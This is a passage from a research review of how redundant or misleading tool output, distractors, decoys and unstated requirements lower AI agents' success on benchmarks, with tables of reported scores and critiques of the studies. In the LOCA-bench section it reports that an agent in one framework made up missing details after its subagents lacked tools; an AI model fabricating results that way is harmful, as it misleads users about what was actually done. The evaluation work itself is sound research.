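| o3 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.27 |

The noise was tuned against o3, but on τ²-bench o3 lost a smaller share of its score without noise than any other model did, so noise tuned against a strong agent evidently has a larger effect on weaker ones.

The 20.8 percent average includes noise in the user's messages, such as contradictory instructions. Averaging the main table's scores by noise source shows that tool noise lowered success on τ²-bench from 0.64 to 0.42, while user noise lowered it to 0.56. On VitaBench, tool noise lowered success from 0.41 to 0.32 and user noise lowered it to 0.33. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model can often repair an unclear request with common sense, but has no other way to learn a fact that a tool failed to return.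 That explanation fits failed calls and missing data, but not excess text, which leaves all the facts in place.

### What noise does during a run

Wang and colleagues also injected noise early, midway or late in the run. For most models, noise in the middle did the most harm. They suggest, but did not test, that an agent is still cautious at the start and has few choices left by the end, while in the middle it makes firm decisions based on what it has read. The result counts against the idea that the harm depends mainly on how long the noisy text stays in the context, because noise from the first few calls would then have been the worst.

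The researchers looked for signs of uncertainty in 50 runs by measuring entropy at each step. Entropy describes how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

> entropy = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Entropy is 1 bit when two tokens are equally likely, and about 0.08 bits when one has a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.01. In clean runs, entropy fell as the agent settled on a solution. User noise raised it at the first step. With tool noise, it became relatively high around the middle of the run and stayed high until late. Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern on single questions, where entropy rose steadily as they increased the number of distractors from zero to ten.

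Wang and colleagues acknowledge that higher entropy accompanies failure but does not explain it. An agent may also be confidently wrong. The agent in the recipe example gave no sign of doubt when it fetched the sponsored records.

Wang and colleagues report that reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they act, often took noise for a meaningful clue instead of discarding it, and built an elaborate argument around it. The researchers attribute this to training on carefully cleaned data. Lee and colleagues observed that models wrote more reasoning, and answered less accurately, as the distractors became more similar to the question. Longer distractors did not lead the models to write more reasoning, so the increase came from the similarity.

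A case from *Beyond Perfect APIs* shows that it can be hard to say what counts as noise. A user asks for the best American restaurant, several turns after a tool returned a user profile listing New York as the preferred location. Qwen3-235B-Thinking adds New York to the search, and the benchmark marks this as wrong because the user did not mention a place. Many people would consider it a sensible inference about an unstated requirement.

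The main table in Wang and colleagues' paper gives mixed support for their conclusion that reasoning models are less robust than others in most settings. On the search tasks, reasoning models lost about 22 percent of their clean score, compared with 18 percent for the rest. On τ²-bench with tool noise, they lost about 31 percent, compared with 38 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 0.71 to 0.48 with reasoning switched off and from 0.73 to 0.57 with it on. In WildAGTEval, Claude Sonnet 4 also lost fewer points to irrelevant items when it reasoned first. Agents that reason still perform worse with noise, but these scores do not show that reasoning generally makes the loss larger.

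Noise can also make a run longer, which success rates do not capture. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, found that a small model, Qwen3-8B, made 7.1 tool calls per retail task in clean conditions and 13.9 under noise. Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPerturb*, found that successful runs by Hunyuan-3-High used 73 percent more tokens on average under noise. The median hardly changed, so the increase came from a few very long runs.

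### How harmful is redundant text?

In WildAGTEval, irrelevant content did more harm than any other complication in the main table. Wang and colleagues describe redundant text as relatively mild and identify failed calls as the worst kind of tool noise.

Part of the disagreement comes from what each study compared. WildAGTEval leaves failed calls out of its table and scores them separately, using a language model to grade the agent's response from 1 to 5. A grade of 2.77 can't be compared with a loss of 12.8 points, so irrelevant content could be the worst of the four complications in the table and still be less harmful than a failed call.

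The losses still differ in size. Wang and colleagues report scores for each type of noise and each model. The table below averages these scores over 16 models, except on HotpotQA, a set of search questions, where it averages over 14.

| Tasks | Clean | Redundant text | Misleading content | Failed calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 72.0% | 64.8% | 51.9% | 31.7% |
| Airline | 72.0% | 56.8% | 57.6% | 57.6% |
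| Food delivery | 48.1% | 46.5% | 45.6% | 20.7% |
| In-store services | 54.8% | 54.8% | 44.3% | 38.3% |
| HotpotQA | 34.9% | 32.5% | 32.5% | 20.4% |

Redundant text reduced the clean score by 0 to 10 percent everywhere except in the airline tasks, where it reduced it by 21 percent. The airline loss matches the loss in WildAGTEval and is about as large as the loss from failed calls.

The in-store and airline rows look unreliable. In the in-store tasks, the scores with redundant text equal the clean scores to the last decimal for all 16 models. Separate runs would hardly ever match this closely, since repeated runs of a single condition varied by about two points. In the airline tasks, 15 of the 16 scores for redundant tool outputs are identical to the scores for redundant user messages in another table. Copying errors seem likely in both cases. The airline scores also appear to come from only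 12 tasks. In the remaining rows, redundant text lowers scores by 10 percent in retail, 3 percent in food delivery and 7 percent on HotpotQA, all well below the 21 percent in WildAGTEval.

One possible reason for the remaining gap is that WildAGTEval adds distractors that resemble what the agent needs, while AgentNoiseBench adds mostly padding that does not. The published examples fit this explanation. In one AgentNoiseBench example, the agent looks up a flight reservation to tell a customer how many suitcases they may bring. The clean record has six fields. The redundant version has twelve, and the additions include the time of booking in three forms, a system log number and a debugging field, none of which resembles a baggage allowance. In WildAGTEval, a sponsored recipe has the same kind of identifier as the recipes the user wants, so the agent could choose it instead.

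The advisory notices in WildAGTEval, like the sponsored items, add unrequested text to a successful result, such as a suggestion to try another function, but they lowered scores by only 1.9 points. The two losses are not strictly comparable, because the notices and the sponsored items were added to sets of functions that only partly overlap. A notice can also distract an agent later in the conversation. In one set of conversations, the output of a tool for setting the temperature also included a mention of the function for adjusting brightness. When the user later asked for a dimmer or brighter light, agents tended to call that function immediately, without first switching the light on. Accuracy fell from 50.0 to 12.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning and from 25.0 to 12.5 percent without it, apparently on a very small number of conversations.

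In the table above, the misleading content resembles a distractor more than the redundant text does. In the published example, the reservation comes with a remark that passengers on similar routes can often bring extra bags for free. Misleading content lowered performance by 20.1 points in retail, compared with 7.2 for redundant text. In food delivery and on HotpotQA, the two lowered performance by almost the same amount.

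Lee and colleagues provide the most direct test because they added both kinds of text to the same agent tasks, which came from the retail and airline sections of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. The added text was a random document, an unrelated chat or a passage resembling the task. The table shows success rates in percent for three of their seven models.

| Tasks | Model | Nothing added | Random document | Unrelated chat | Look-alike passage |
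|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.8 | 70.4 | 40.0 | 25.2 |
| Retail | gpt-oss-120b | 67.8 | 56.9 | 32.2 | 25.4 |
| Retail | DeepSeek-R1 | 63.9 | 36.1 | 36.1 | 26.3 |
| Airline | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 44.0 |
| Airline | gpt-oss-120b | 49.2 | 40.2 | 32.0 | 34.0 |
| Airline | DeepSeek-R1 | 53.5 | 26.0 | 36.0 | 38.7 |

In the retail tasks, look-alike passages did the most harm to each of the seven models. In the airline tasks, a random document or an unrelated chat did at least as much harm to five of the seven. Resemblance therefore matters much more in some tasks than in others. However, the unrelated chat does resemble the agent's task in form, because that task is also a conversation with a customer. The added text also appeared alongside the problem rather than in a tool output, which may have made it easier or harder to ignore.

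Command-line agents show a clearer gradient, resisting fewer distractors as the distractors become more relevant to the task. *No More, No Less* (2026) placed distractors next to a useful cue in the agents' workspaces and varied how closely they matched the task. MiniMax-M2.7 resisted 88 percent of the distractors with no specific connection to the task, 68 percent of those that matched only the surrounding workspace, and 50 percent of those highly relevant to the task. Qwen-3.6-35B showed the same trend.

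The kind of added text therefore explains much of the disagreement, but the two studies also measure success differently. WildAGTEval scores single turns, so an agent that fetches the wrong recipe cannot correct itself later. Wang and colleagues score whole tasks, in which an agent may recover from a bad step or make things worse. Neither study reports both measures for the same noise, so the effect of this difference is unknown.

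The most harmful type of noise can differ between tasks, even when the test method stays the same. *AgentPerturb* added redundant, missing or incorrect information to two benchmarks and tested ten recent models with the same harness. Redundant information did the most harm on APEX-Agents, which consists of professional work such as investment banking and law. Missing information did the most harm on Toolathlon, where agents work across several software applications. Newer models are also still vulnerable to noise. GPT-5.6 Sol lost 5.7 percent of its clean score on APEX-Agents and 12.6 percent on Toolathlon. Most of the noise was in instructions, earlier conversation and tool descriptions, so these results are only indirect evidence about tool outputs.

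These experiments provide little evidence about very long outputs. Six extra fields in a reservation add perhaps a hundred tokens, whereas real tool outputs can run to thousands. The mild effect of redundancy in AgentNoiseBench shows that agents cope fairly well with a little padding, but they may not cope as well with a lot.

### Training agents with noise

If agents handle noise badly because they learned from clean examples, training them with noise might help. Chen and colleagues, some of whom also worked on AgentNoiseBench, tested this with NoisyAgent, a reinforcement learning method. They trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, on simulated tasks. Each model attempted each task 64 times, and training made the choices in its better attempts more likely.

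Training begins without noise. The program then adds noise (difficult user behaviour or altered tool outputs) to up to half of the attempts. Whenever the success rate with noise comes within 5 percentage points of the rate without it, the program makes the noise more frequent and more severe.

The method scores each attempt only against others in the same condition:

> advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

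Suppose 24 of 32 clean attempts succeed and 8 of 32 noisy ones do. A clean success gets an advantage of 0.58 and a noisy success gets 1.73, so the model learns more from each noisy success. If the program pooled all 64 attempts, every success would get an advantage of 1.

The table compares NoisyAgent with GSPO, the same reinforcement-learning algorithm without noise. The scores are average success rates over six groups of tasks from τ²-bench and VitaBench. The noisy versions of the tasks come from AgentNoiseBench.

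| Model | Training | Clean tasks | Noisy tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 19.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Without noise | 28.6% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | With noise | 29.9% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | None | 28.7% | 21.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | Without noise | 35.9% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | With noise | 37.7% | 32.1% |

Training with noise raised scores by about 4 to 5 points on noisy tasks and 1 to 2 points on clean ones, narrowing the gap between the two by more than a third. Ordinary training helped more than adding noise did. For the smaller model, ordinary training raised the score on noisy tasks by 7.2 points, and adding noise raised it by another 3.8.

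The amount of noise used in training affects the results. On the noisy food-delivery tasks, Qwen3-8B scored 21.50 percent after training with the full method, 16.00 percent after training without noise, and 13.25 percent after training with noise in every attempt. The last score is only slightly above the 11.75 percent it scored with no training. Scores on the clean tasks fell in the same way. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to unstable training.

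The trained model also made fewer tool calls on noisy retail tasks (11.4 instead of 13.9), which keeps some unnecessary output out of the context, but its responses were about twice as long.

The test used the same broad categories of noise as the training, so the benefit may not carry over to other kinds of noise. Chen and colleagues also report no separate scores for redundant text, so the gains could come mostly from better recovery after failed calls, which would not help an agent that has too much text to read.

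Lee and colleagues trained models specifically to handle irrelevant text, with mixed results. On the τ-bench retail tasks with look-alike passages, Qwen3-4B succeeded 13.0 percent of the time before training. Teaching it to imitate good answers lowered its success rate to 8.6 percent, while reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers raised it to 23.1 percent. Adding a reward for picking out the useful information raised the average across the 11 tests, but on these tasks the success rate was slightly lower, at 22.4 percent. The larger Qwen3-30B started at 21.9 percent, and neither form of reinforcement learning improved on that.

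## Planning tasks with more data, decoys and unstated requirements

Some researchers test agents by changing the environment that the tools act on. They add products to a shop, include wrong options that look right until the agent checks the whole plan, or leave some of the user's wishes unstated. Agents do worse after each change, but only adding products makes tool outputs much longer.

An agent may miss an unstated requirement because it lies deep in a long output, or because the agent never looked for it. Only the first would support the claim that verbose outputs make agents miss such requirements. An experiment would need to vary both output length and unstated requirements to tell these explanations apart, and no published study appears to do this.

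### Shorter tables for travel planning

An early test used TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which a model plans a multi-day trip within a budget. In *Can We Rely on LLM Agents to Draft Long-Horizon Plans?*, Chen, Pesaranghader and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5-Turbo all the information it needed in one prompt, with about 10,000 tokens of tables on transport, hotels, restaurants and attractions. They then cut the tables by about 60 percent. The results below cover 1,000 requests.

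| Plans that | Full tables | Shortened tables |
|---|---|---|
| met every condition | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| met all conditions stated in the request | 4.9% | 10.7% |
| met all commonsense conditions | 3.5% | 12.3% |

The researchers deleted padding, such as phone numbers and websites, but also options that broke a stated condition, such as restaurants serving the wrong cuisine. Removing those options did part of the planning for the model, so the gain on stated conditions is unsurprising.

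The gain on commonsense conditions is more interesting because these are mostly unstated requirements, such as not repeating a restaurant and respecting a hotel's minimum stay. The deletions did not target these conditions, so the shorter text may have helped the model meet them. But the category includes naming only places that appear in the tables, which tests reading more than inference. The model is also long obsolete, and it failed on more than 97 percent of requests even with the shortened tables.

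### More data behind the same request

Zeng, Huang and He (2026), in *LOCA-bench*, instead enlarged the data. They adapted 15 tasks from Toolathlon and wrote programs that generate the emails, databases and files behind each one. In one task, the agent collects final-exam details from a course website and from emails, then enters them in a spreadsheet. The researchers can set the number of courses, the share of exams announced by email and the amount of distracting text without changing the request.

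Data size is the number of tokens in everything an agent would need to read, measured by fetching it all with scripted tool calls. Each task has five random versions at each of seven sizes, from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, which gives 75 runs per model at each size. A script passes or fails each run based on the final state of the files and databases. The table shows success rates in percent for five of the seven models.

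| Model | Context window | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 96K | 128K | 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200K | 96.0 | 84.0 | 84.0 | 65.3 | 45.3 | 34.0 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 400K | 72.0 | 70.7 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 44.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,050K | 64.0 | 57.3 | 40.0 | 36.0 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 130K | 78.7 | 80.0 | 61.3 | 45.3 | 16.0 | 10.7 | 6.7 |
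| Kimi K2 Thinking | 260K | 74.7 | 56.0 | 38.7 | 25.3 | 13.3 | 8.0 | 2.7 |

Running out of context space explains part of the decline. When a run outgrew the model's window, the harness dropped the earliest text. DeepSeek's window is 130,000 tokens long. Its runs averaged that length at the 64K size and 254,000 tokens at the 96K size, and its success rate fell from 45.3 to 16.0 percent. But Gemini's success rate also fell by almost three quarters, even though its runs averaged at most 142,000 tokens in a window of more than a million.

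As with the longer JSON responses, more data can also mean more work, such as more exams to enter, and one wrong entry fails the run. Suppose an agent handles each record correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others. Then:

> chance of success with *n* records = *p*^*n*

If *p*, the probability of handling each record correctly, is 0.99, the agent succeeds 90 percent of the time with 10 records and 37 percent with 100. It could therefore fail much more often on larger data even if its accuracy on each record stays the same. Zeng and colleagues show that agents perform poorly when the same request involves more data, but their experiment does not isolate the effect of irrelevant text.

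### What goes wrong in the larger versions

The amount that agents read did not keep up with the data at the largest size. GPT-5.2 collected about 10,000 tokens of tool output at the 8K size and 99,000 at the 96K size, roughly in line with the data, but only 125,000 at the 256K size. A precise database query can sometimes reduce how much an agent needs to read, but Zeng and colleagues also found runs that stopped too early. In one, the agent had to list all products in a shop that met certain criteria. It fetched the first 100, found none that qualified and ended the task, although the shop had more than 200.

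The researchers suggest that the long output made the agent assume it had seen the whole catalogue. That is plausible, but a larger shop also has more pages to miss, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations. In this run, the immediate problem was that the agent's context contained too little of the relevant output.

Other agents lost track of what they had read. One retrieved a vibration reading of 1.61 for a factory machine but typed 2.46 into the code for its report, which then raised a false alarm about a normal reading. In the exam task, an agent used the announcements on the course website but ignored the exams announced by email.

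Agents also broke explicit instructions. One was told to record results in an existing file without changing the column names, but it replaced "A_conversion %" with "A_conversion_pct". The researchers say the agent had not inspected the file, yet the run they published includes a call to read it. If that call succeeded, the agent had the right names in its context and failed to use them.

Zeng and colleagues report that such failures were rare in short contexts. They give examples but no counts, so it is unclear which of these behaviours accounts for most of the decline.

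### Managing the context during the task

The researchers also tested six ways of managing the context at the 128K size. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Strategy | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7 | 21.3 | 38.7 |
| Delete older tool calls and outputs | 12.0 | 24.0 | 40.0 |
| Delete older reasoning | 12.0 | 28.0 | 37.3 |
| Replace the history with a summary | 13.3 | 24.0 | 36.0 |
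| Tell the model how much space is left | 4.0 | 33.3 | 41.3 |
| Let the model keep notes in files | 8.0 | 30.7 | 44.0 |
| Let the model call tools from code | 24.0 | 30.7 | 49.3 |

One run equals 1.3 points, so most of the differences in the three rows on deleting and summarising amount to one or two runs. Calling tools from code has the most consistent support. Each model in the table succeeded on 7 to 10 more runs with it, and Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 34.0 to 40.0 percent, or to 49.3 percent with Anthropic's own version of the feature.

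With this strategy, a script processes the tool outputs and returns only the result to the model. Runs became shorter for all four models, but the shorter context may not be the only reason for the gain. In the published example, the agent's script requests pages of products until none are left. This keeps the agent from stopping at the first 100 products, and it would do so even if every page went into the context.

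Telling the model how much space is left helped Gemini by 12 points, even though it removes no text. It may have hurt DeepSeek, which lost 5 runs. A more elaborate harness can also lower scores. When Claude ran inside Anthropic's agent framework, its score fell from 34.0 to 26.7 percent. It launched subagents, which are separate helper runs, without giving them the tools they needed, and later made up some of the missing details.

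*Beyond Memory* (2026) reports newer LOCA-bench tests of three models, in which success again generally declined as the data grew. One method's success rate held roughly steady from 96K to 256K tokens and beat the strongest alternative by 11 to 16 points at the largest size. The method keeps a record of the current state of the world and the unmet requirements, so the agent does not have to reconstruct them from its history. This suggests that difficulty tracking this information is part of the problem, although the method also checks for inconsistent updates and stalled runs, which may account for some of the gain.

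### Longer plans and more decoys

*AgentCE-Bench* (Yang, Song et al., 2026) controls the length of a plan and the number of decoys separately. Each task is a grid of 35 cells, such as a timetable with five days and seven time slots. Between 1 and 21 cells are blank, and the agent must fill each one from a list of 25 candidates. The researchers call these blanks "hidden slots", but the agent knows which cells to fill and has tools to check whether its choices are valid, so the blanks are not unstated requirements.

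Some conditions apply to a single cell and others to the whole grid. In one example, a course must have a price of at most 460 and a difficulty of at most 4, while the full timetable must reach 85 credits and cost no more than 10,895. Of the 25 candidates, 17 break a condition for the cell, so the agent can rule them out immediately. Another seven are decoys, which meet the cell's conditions but make the whole timetable invalid, and the remaining candidate is correct.

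Decoys multiply the combinations that an agent may have to consider. Suppose there are five blanks, with 7, 5, 2, 1 and 0 decoys. The number of combinations that pass every check on individual cells is:

> (7 + 1) × (5 + 1) × (2 + 1) × (1 + 1) × (0 + 1) = 288

Only one of these satisfies the conditions for the whole grid. Without decoys, there would be just one combination to begin with.

With no decoys, the number of steps grew roughly in proportion to the number of blanks. With 15 blanks, success declined for all three models as the number of decoys rose from 0 to 25. Across the full benchmark of 324 tasks, 13 models scored between 0.6 and 84.9 percent, and the stronger ones did worse as the number of blanks or decoys increased. Each combination of blank and decoy counts has only six tasks, so the general trend is more reliable than any individual result.

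Each decoy replaces an item that would have been easy to reject, so the candidate lists do not get longer. Even 25 decoys across 15 blanks are a small share of the 375 candidates. The decline is therefore evidence about planning rather than verbosity. An agent that reads every candidate perfectly can still choose a decoy if it does not work out the consequences for the rest of the grid. The sponsored results in WildAGTEval can also do harm without adding much text.

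### Missing a requirement in a small world

Agents also miss unstated requirements when there is little to read. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter tested 16 models on 205 simulated tasks based on iPhone actions. Each task's simulated world contains only three to five apps, devices or settings, with a few possible actions each, and the agent cannot ask the user for clarification. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met all the requirements in 48.3 percent of the tasks.

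In one task, a user wants to share a colleague's AirPods so that each of them can listen to a podcast with one earbud. The phone plays in stereo with the balance shifted to the right, so the two listeners would hear different things. The agent should connect the AirPods, switch to mono and centre the balance. The tool that reveals the problem returns just two values, so if an agent misses it, long output is not the cause.

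Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 runs that met only some requirements, choosing cases where the agent could have discovered the missing information. Agents commonly acted without exploring first, for example by not checking the calendar for conflicts. They also switched on a main feature without the settings it depends on, or changed a setting without considering whether the change should be temporary.

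The researchers kept a task only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed, so the 48.3 percent does not estimate how often agents fail in ordinary use. They also kept the worlds small on purpose. Sirdeshmukh (2025), in *Implicit Intelligence and Agent‑as‑a-World*, advises designers that more detail "often adds noise, not value". Small worlds make the test clearer, but the test then does not measure how noise affects an agent's ability to find an unstated requirement.

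*π-Bench* (2026) describes a similar pattern in longer work with a personal assistant. Agents often completed what the user explicitly asked for but did not address preferences and formatting requirements until the user stated them.

### Hidden wishes in shopping tasks

Du and colleagues built the 662 tasks in EComAgentBench from a catalogue of 3.7 million Amazon products. An agent can make up to 100 tool calls before it recommends one product. It succeeds if that product is the one the researchers chose as the answer, or another that meets every requirement. Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the seven models, succeeding on 57.1 percent of the tasks.

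Some requirements are only implied in the query. For example, the request for a wireless charger mentions an "older one-way trapezoidal cord connector", which the agent must recognise as micro USB. The table groups the same 662 tasks in two ways and gives the average accuracy of the seven models.

| Grouping | Tasks | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 implicit requirements | 215 | 51.8% |
| 2 implicit requirements | 335 | 36.1% |
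| 3 or more implicit requirements | 112 | 27.2% |
| 8–9 requirements in total | 288 | 34.8% |
| 10 requirements in total | 174 | 43.5% |
| 11 or more requirements in total | 200 | 43.4% |

Accuracy almost halves as the number of implicit requirements increases, but it does not fall as the total number of requirements increases. Explicit requirements may make the search easier by narrowing down the products. However, the comparison is between different tasks, and those with many implicit requirements may be harder for other reasons. The model also has the query, including its implicit requirements, from the start. The result is therefore about interpreting a request, and is only weak evidence of how well a model finds a clue in a tool output.

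Some models searched extensively and asked the shopper questions late or not at all, while the GPT models searched less and asked early. GPT-5.4 asked questions in every task, usually almost immediately.

| Model | Searches per task | Questions per task | Runs finished | Accuracy | Requirements met that only the shopper reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16.8 | 0.3 | 84.6% | 57.1% | 68.6% |
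| Kimi K2.6 | 14.6 | 0.5 | 88.7% | 46.4% | 64.1% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 15.3 | 1.4 | 95.6% | 36.6% | 59.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 99.4% | 47.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5 | 7.6 | 2.6 | 97.7% | 39.6% | 64.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 4.6 | 3.1 | 100.0% | 31.6% | 60.2% |

Neither strategy is clearly better. The agents that searched most were more likely to use up their calls without recommending anything, but Claude Opus 4.6 still had the highest accuracy. It met nearly as many of the requirements in the last column as GPT-5.4 did, while asking less than a tenth as many questions. This was possible because an agent that finds the right product from the other clues also meets the requirements it never discovered. A high score in the last column is therefore weak evidence that an agent learned what the shopper wanted.

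Failures involving product reviews give a rare indication of whether agents overlook text they have retrieved. Du and colleagues checked 104 cases in which an agent had found some reviews of the product it recommended but failed a requirement based on reviews. The retrieved reviews contained text supporting the requirement in only 28 cases. In the other 76, the agent had not found the evidence, so it cannot have failed by overlooking that evidence in a long output.

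The benchmark does not vary the length of tool outputs, and the saved runs record the number of calls but not the number of tokens. Readers therefore cannot tell from the published figures whether agents missed more unstated requirements when they had more text in their context.

### The same request, stated or unstated

*τ-Rec-Books* (Narasimhan and Narasimhan, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison by presenting each request in three versions. In the first, a simulated user states every requirement. In the second, the user states one and reveals the rest when asked. In the third, the user never reveals one or more of the requirements, and the agent must infer them by proposing books and seeing which ones the user rejects. The average success rate across four agents (including GPT-6.1 Sol) and two search tools was 97.5 percent in the first version, 75.6 percent in the second and 28.3 percent in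 the third.

The main problem in the second version was that agents did not ask about unstated requirements. GPT-6.1 Sol learned none of these requirements in 40 to 49 percent of its runs, depending on the search tool. It succeeded in all 101 runs where it learned all of them. On a subset of the tasks, adding an instruction to ask about unstated requirements raised its success rate by 59 percentage points.

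In the third version, 78 percent of the failures came from recommending a book that the agent had never proposed to the user. One agent ran 93 searches for a science-fiction book without learning that the user also wanted it to be for young adults. More searching did not help, because the user revealed this requirement through reactions to proposed books. The agent proposed *I, Robot*, which the user rejected, and then recommended *Fahrenheit 451* without proposing it first.

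In the shopping tasks, by contrast, agents often failed to act on preferences they had already read in the shopper's profile. The book tasks use only four kinds of information, such as genre and language, so agents can easily apply a requirement once they know it. Finding a requirement and acting on it are separate skills, and how hard each one is depends on the task.

Agents may also need tool outputs to notice that a task is missing information. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) contains tasks with three to five gaps that an agent can resolve only by asking a person. On database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 61 percent of the gaps when it could inspect the database and 11 percent when it had only the task description.

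### Long outputs and unstated requirements together

Some benchmarks combine a large amount of text with an unstated need. *Beyond Reactivity* (Pasternak, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2025) hides a workplace problem, such as a missed deadline, among about 80 emails, calendar entries and documents. The agent must find the problem in about 108,000 tokens of text without being told what it is, then choose the right response. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 did best, each scoring 0.40 out of 1 for the response.

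Three people averaged 0.67 on a version of about 1,000 tokens, from which the researchers had removed the irrelevant documents. Pasternak and colleagues conclude that the difficulty comes largely from the length of the text. However, no model received the short version and no person attempted the long one, so the gap could equally reflect a difference between people and models.

The same study also shows that reading less can hurt performance. Three agent frameworks built on GPT-5-mini searched the documents with tools instead of receiving them all at once. The best scored 0.11, although GPT-5-mini performed close to GPT-5 when it had the full text. The researchers think the search tools were probably responsible. It is hard for an agent to search for a problem it hasn't yet identified.

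*Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (2026) also combines hidden but decisive information with distractors, but every task includes both. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) comes closer to a joint test because it adds distractors both when the evidence for a decision is available and when the researchers withhold it. When the evidence was available, distractors led DeepSeek to make 1.65 more lookups on average. But withheld evidence is not the same as an unstated user requirement, so this study does not settle the question either.

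The table shows what the main studies varied.

| Study | Amount of text or data | Unstated requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, TravelPlanner | Varied | Present in both conditions |
| Zeng and colleagues | Varied | Not varied |
| Yang and colleagues | Same number of candidates per blank | Not tested |
| Sirdeshmukh and Wetter | Always small | Present in every task |
| Du and colleagues | Not varied | Number differs between tasks |
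| Pasternak and colleagues | Always large for models | Present in every task |
| Narasimhan and Narasimhan | Catalogue size varied | Varied |

Narasimhan and Narasimhan come closest to varying both. When they enlarged their catalogue from 5,000 to 20,000 books, success fell by 4.2 points with keyword search and by 0.8 points with a search tool that filters by field. But they left the third version of the requests out of this test. Both tools also return at most 20 books at a time, so the agents had more books to search through, but each result stayed about the same length.

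A direct test would run the same tasks with short and long outputs, and with the requirement either stated by the user or discoverable only from a tool output. The quantity of interest is the extra harm from length when the requirement is unstated:

> extra harm = (short − long, when unstated) − (short − long, when stated)

Here "short" and "long" are the success rates with short and long outputs. Suppose long outputs lower success from 90 to 80 percent when the user states the requirement and from 70 to 45 percent when the agent has to discover it. The extra harm is 25 − 10 = 15 percentage points. A result of zero would mean that long outputs harm agents equally in both cases. The book benchmark already has matched requests and catalogues of different sizes, so its designers could run this test by placing the clue to the requirement in the book records and varying how much text each search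 returns.

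## What runs on real tools and in real sessions show

Agents also get long outputs that no researcher planted, because a web page, database or code repository is large. Benchmarks built on real tools include some of these cases, and because researchers choose the tasks, they can check whether the agent succeeded. Logs of real users' sessions record how much text agents read in everyday work, but rarely whether the user got the right result.

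### Overlong outputs in Toolathlon

*The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced Toolathlon, the benchmark whose tasks Zeng and colleagues later enlarged. It has 108 tasks across 32 applications, including email, online shops and company databases. The outputs come from real software, although Li, Zhao and colleagues filled many of the accounts and databases themselves. Each model attempted each task three times, and the best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, succeeded in 38.6 percent of its attempts.

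Toolathlon's harness cuts any tool output at 100,000 characters, or about 25,000 tokens, and lets the agent search and page through the rest. Depending on the model, roughly 15 to 35 percent of runs contained an overlong output, such as the source code of a web page or every record in a database. Most models succeeded less often in these runs, but a few did about as well as in their other runs.

The tasks that produce long outputs may simply be harder. In the hypothetical example below, long outputs have no effect on success, but they occur more often in hard tasks.

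| | Successes with a long output | Successes without one |
|---|---|---|
| Harder tasks | 10 of 50 (20%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| Easier tasks | 4 of 10 (40%) | 36 of 90 (40%) |
| All tasks | 14 of 60 (23%) | 46 of 140 (33%) |

Li and colleagues reply that tasks with overlong outputs are often "logically straightforward", such as comparing prices or extracting data. If so, difficult reasoning is probably not the main reason agents succeed less often on them. But a simple task can still take a lot of work, as the larger versions of Zeng and colleagues' tasks do.

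The agent's skill may also matter. All the models had the same tasks, yet some received overlong outputs about twice as often as others, so the outputs depended partly on what the agents requested. An agent that lists a whole database instead of querying it for ten records may be weaker in other ways too. Each model attempted each task three times, and comparing the attempts that had an overlong output with those that did not would remove the differences between tasks, but the paper does not give this comparison.

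Its published failures include cases where agents read too little as well as too much. Claude Sonnet 4 had to record the tasks of more than ten developers from a code repository. It entered 91 rows instead of 116 because it did not go through all the branches and files. In another run, it had to publish an AI model with its documentation page, the README. It chose the right version of the model but did not upload the images that the README displays. The user had not mentioned the images, but the agent had read the README and should have inferred that they were necessary. The clue was in a tool output, but the run does not show whether the surrounding text caused the agent to miss it.

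### Reading 900 runs by hand

Reading individual runs can show what an agent did with a particular output, which success rates do not. In *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, Roig (2025) manually examined 900 runs from the KAMI benchmark. Three models, Granite 4 Small, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.1, each attempted ten tasks 30 times. The tasks involved files, spreadsheets and databases. KAMI's designers put distractors in some tasks, so this evidence is less natural than Toolathlon's.

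In the clearest case of distraction, an agent had a database with six tables but needed only three. The task was to add up the revenue from one product category in one region. The column ORDER_AMT already contained the revenue from each order, but all three models sometimes multiplied it by BASE_PRICE, a column in a table they did not need. For an order of three items at $20 each, this would turn $60 of revenue into $1,200. DeepSeek, the strongest of the three models, failed 10 of its 30 attempts, all for this reason.

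Roig attributes the mistake to a tendency to use all the information provided. A description of six tables is short, so length is probably not the cause. Roig also cites a spreadsheet task in which three of the four files are distractors, but the failures described on that task have other causes, such as estimating a total by eye. DeepSeek completed the task in all 30 attempts.

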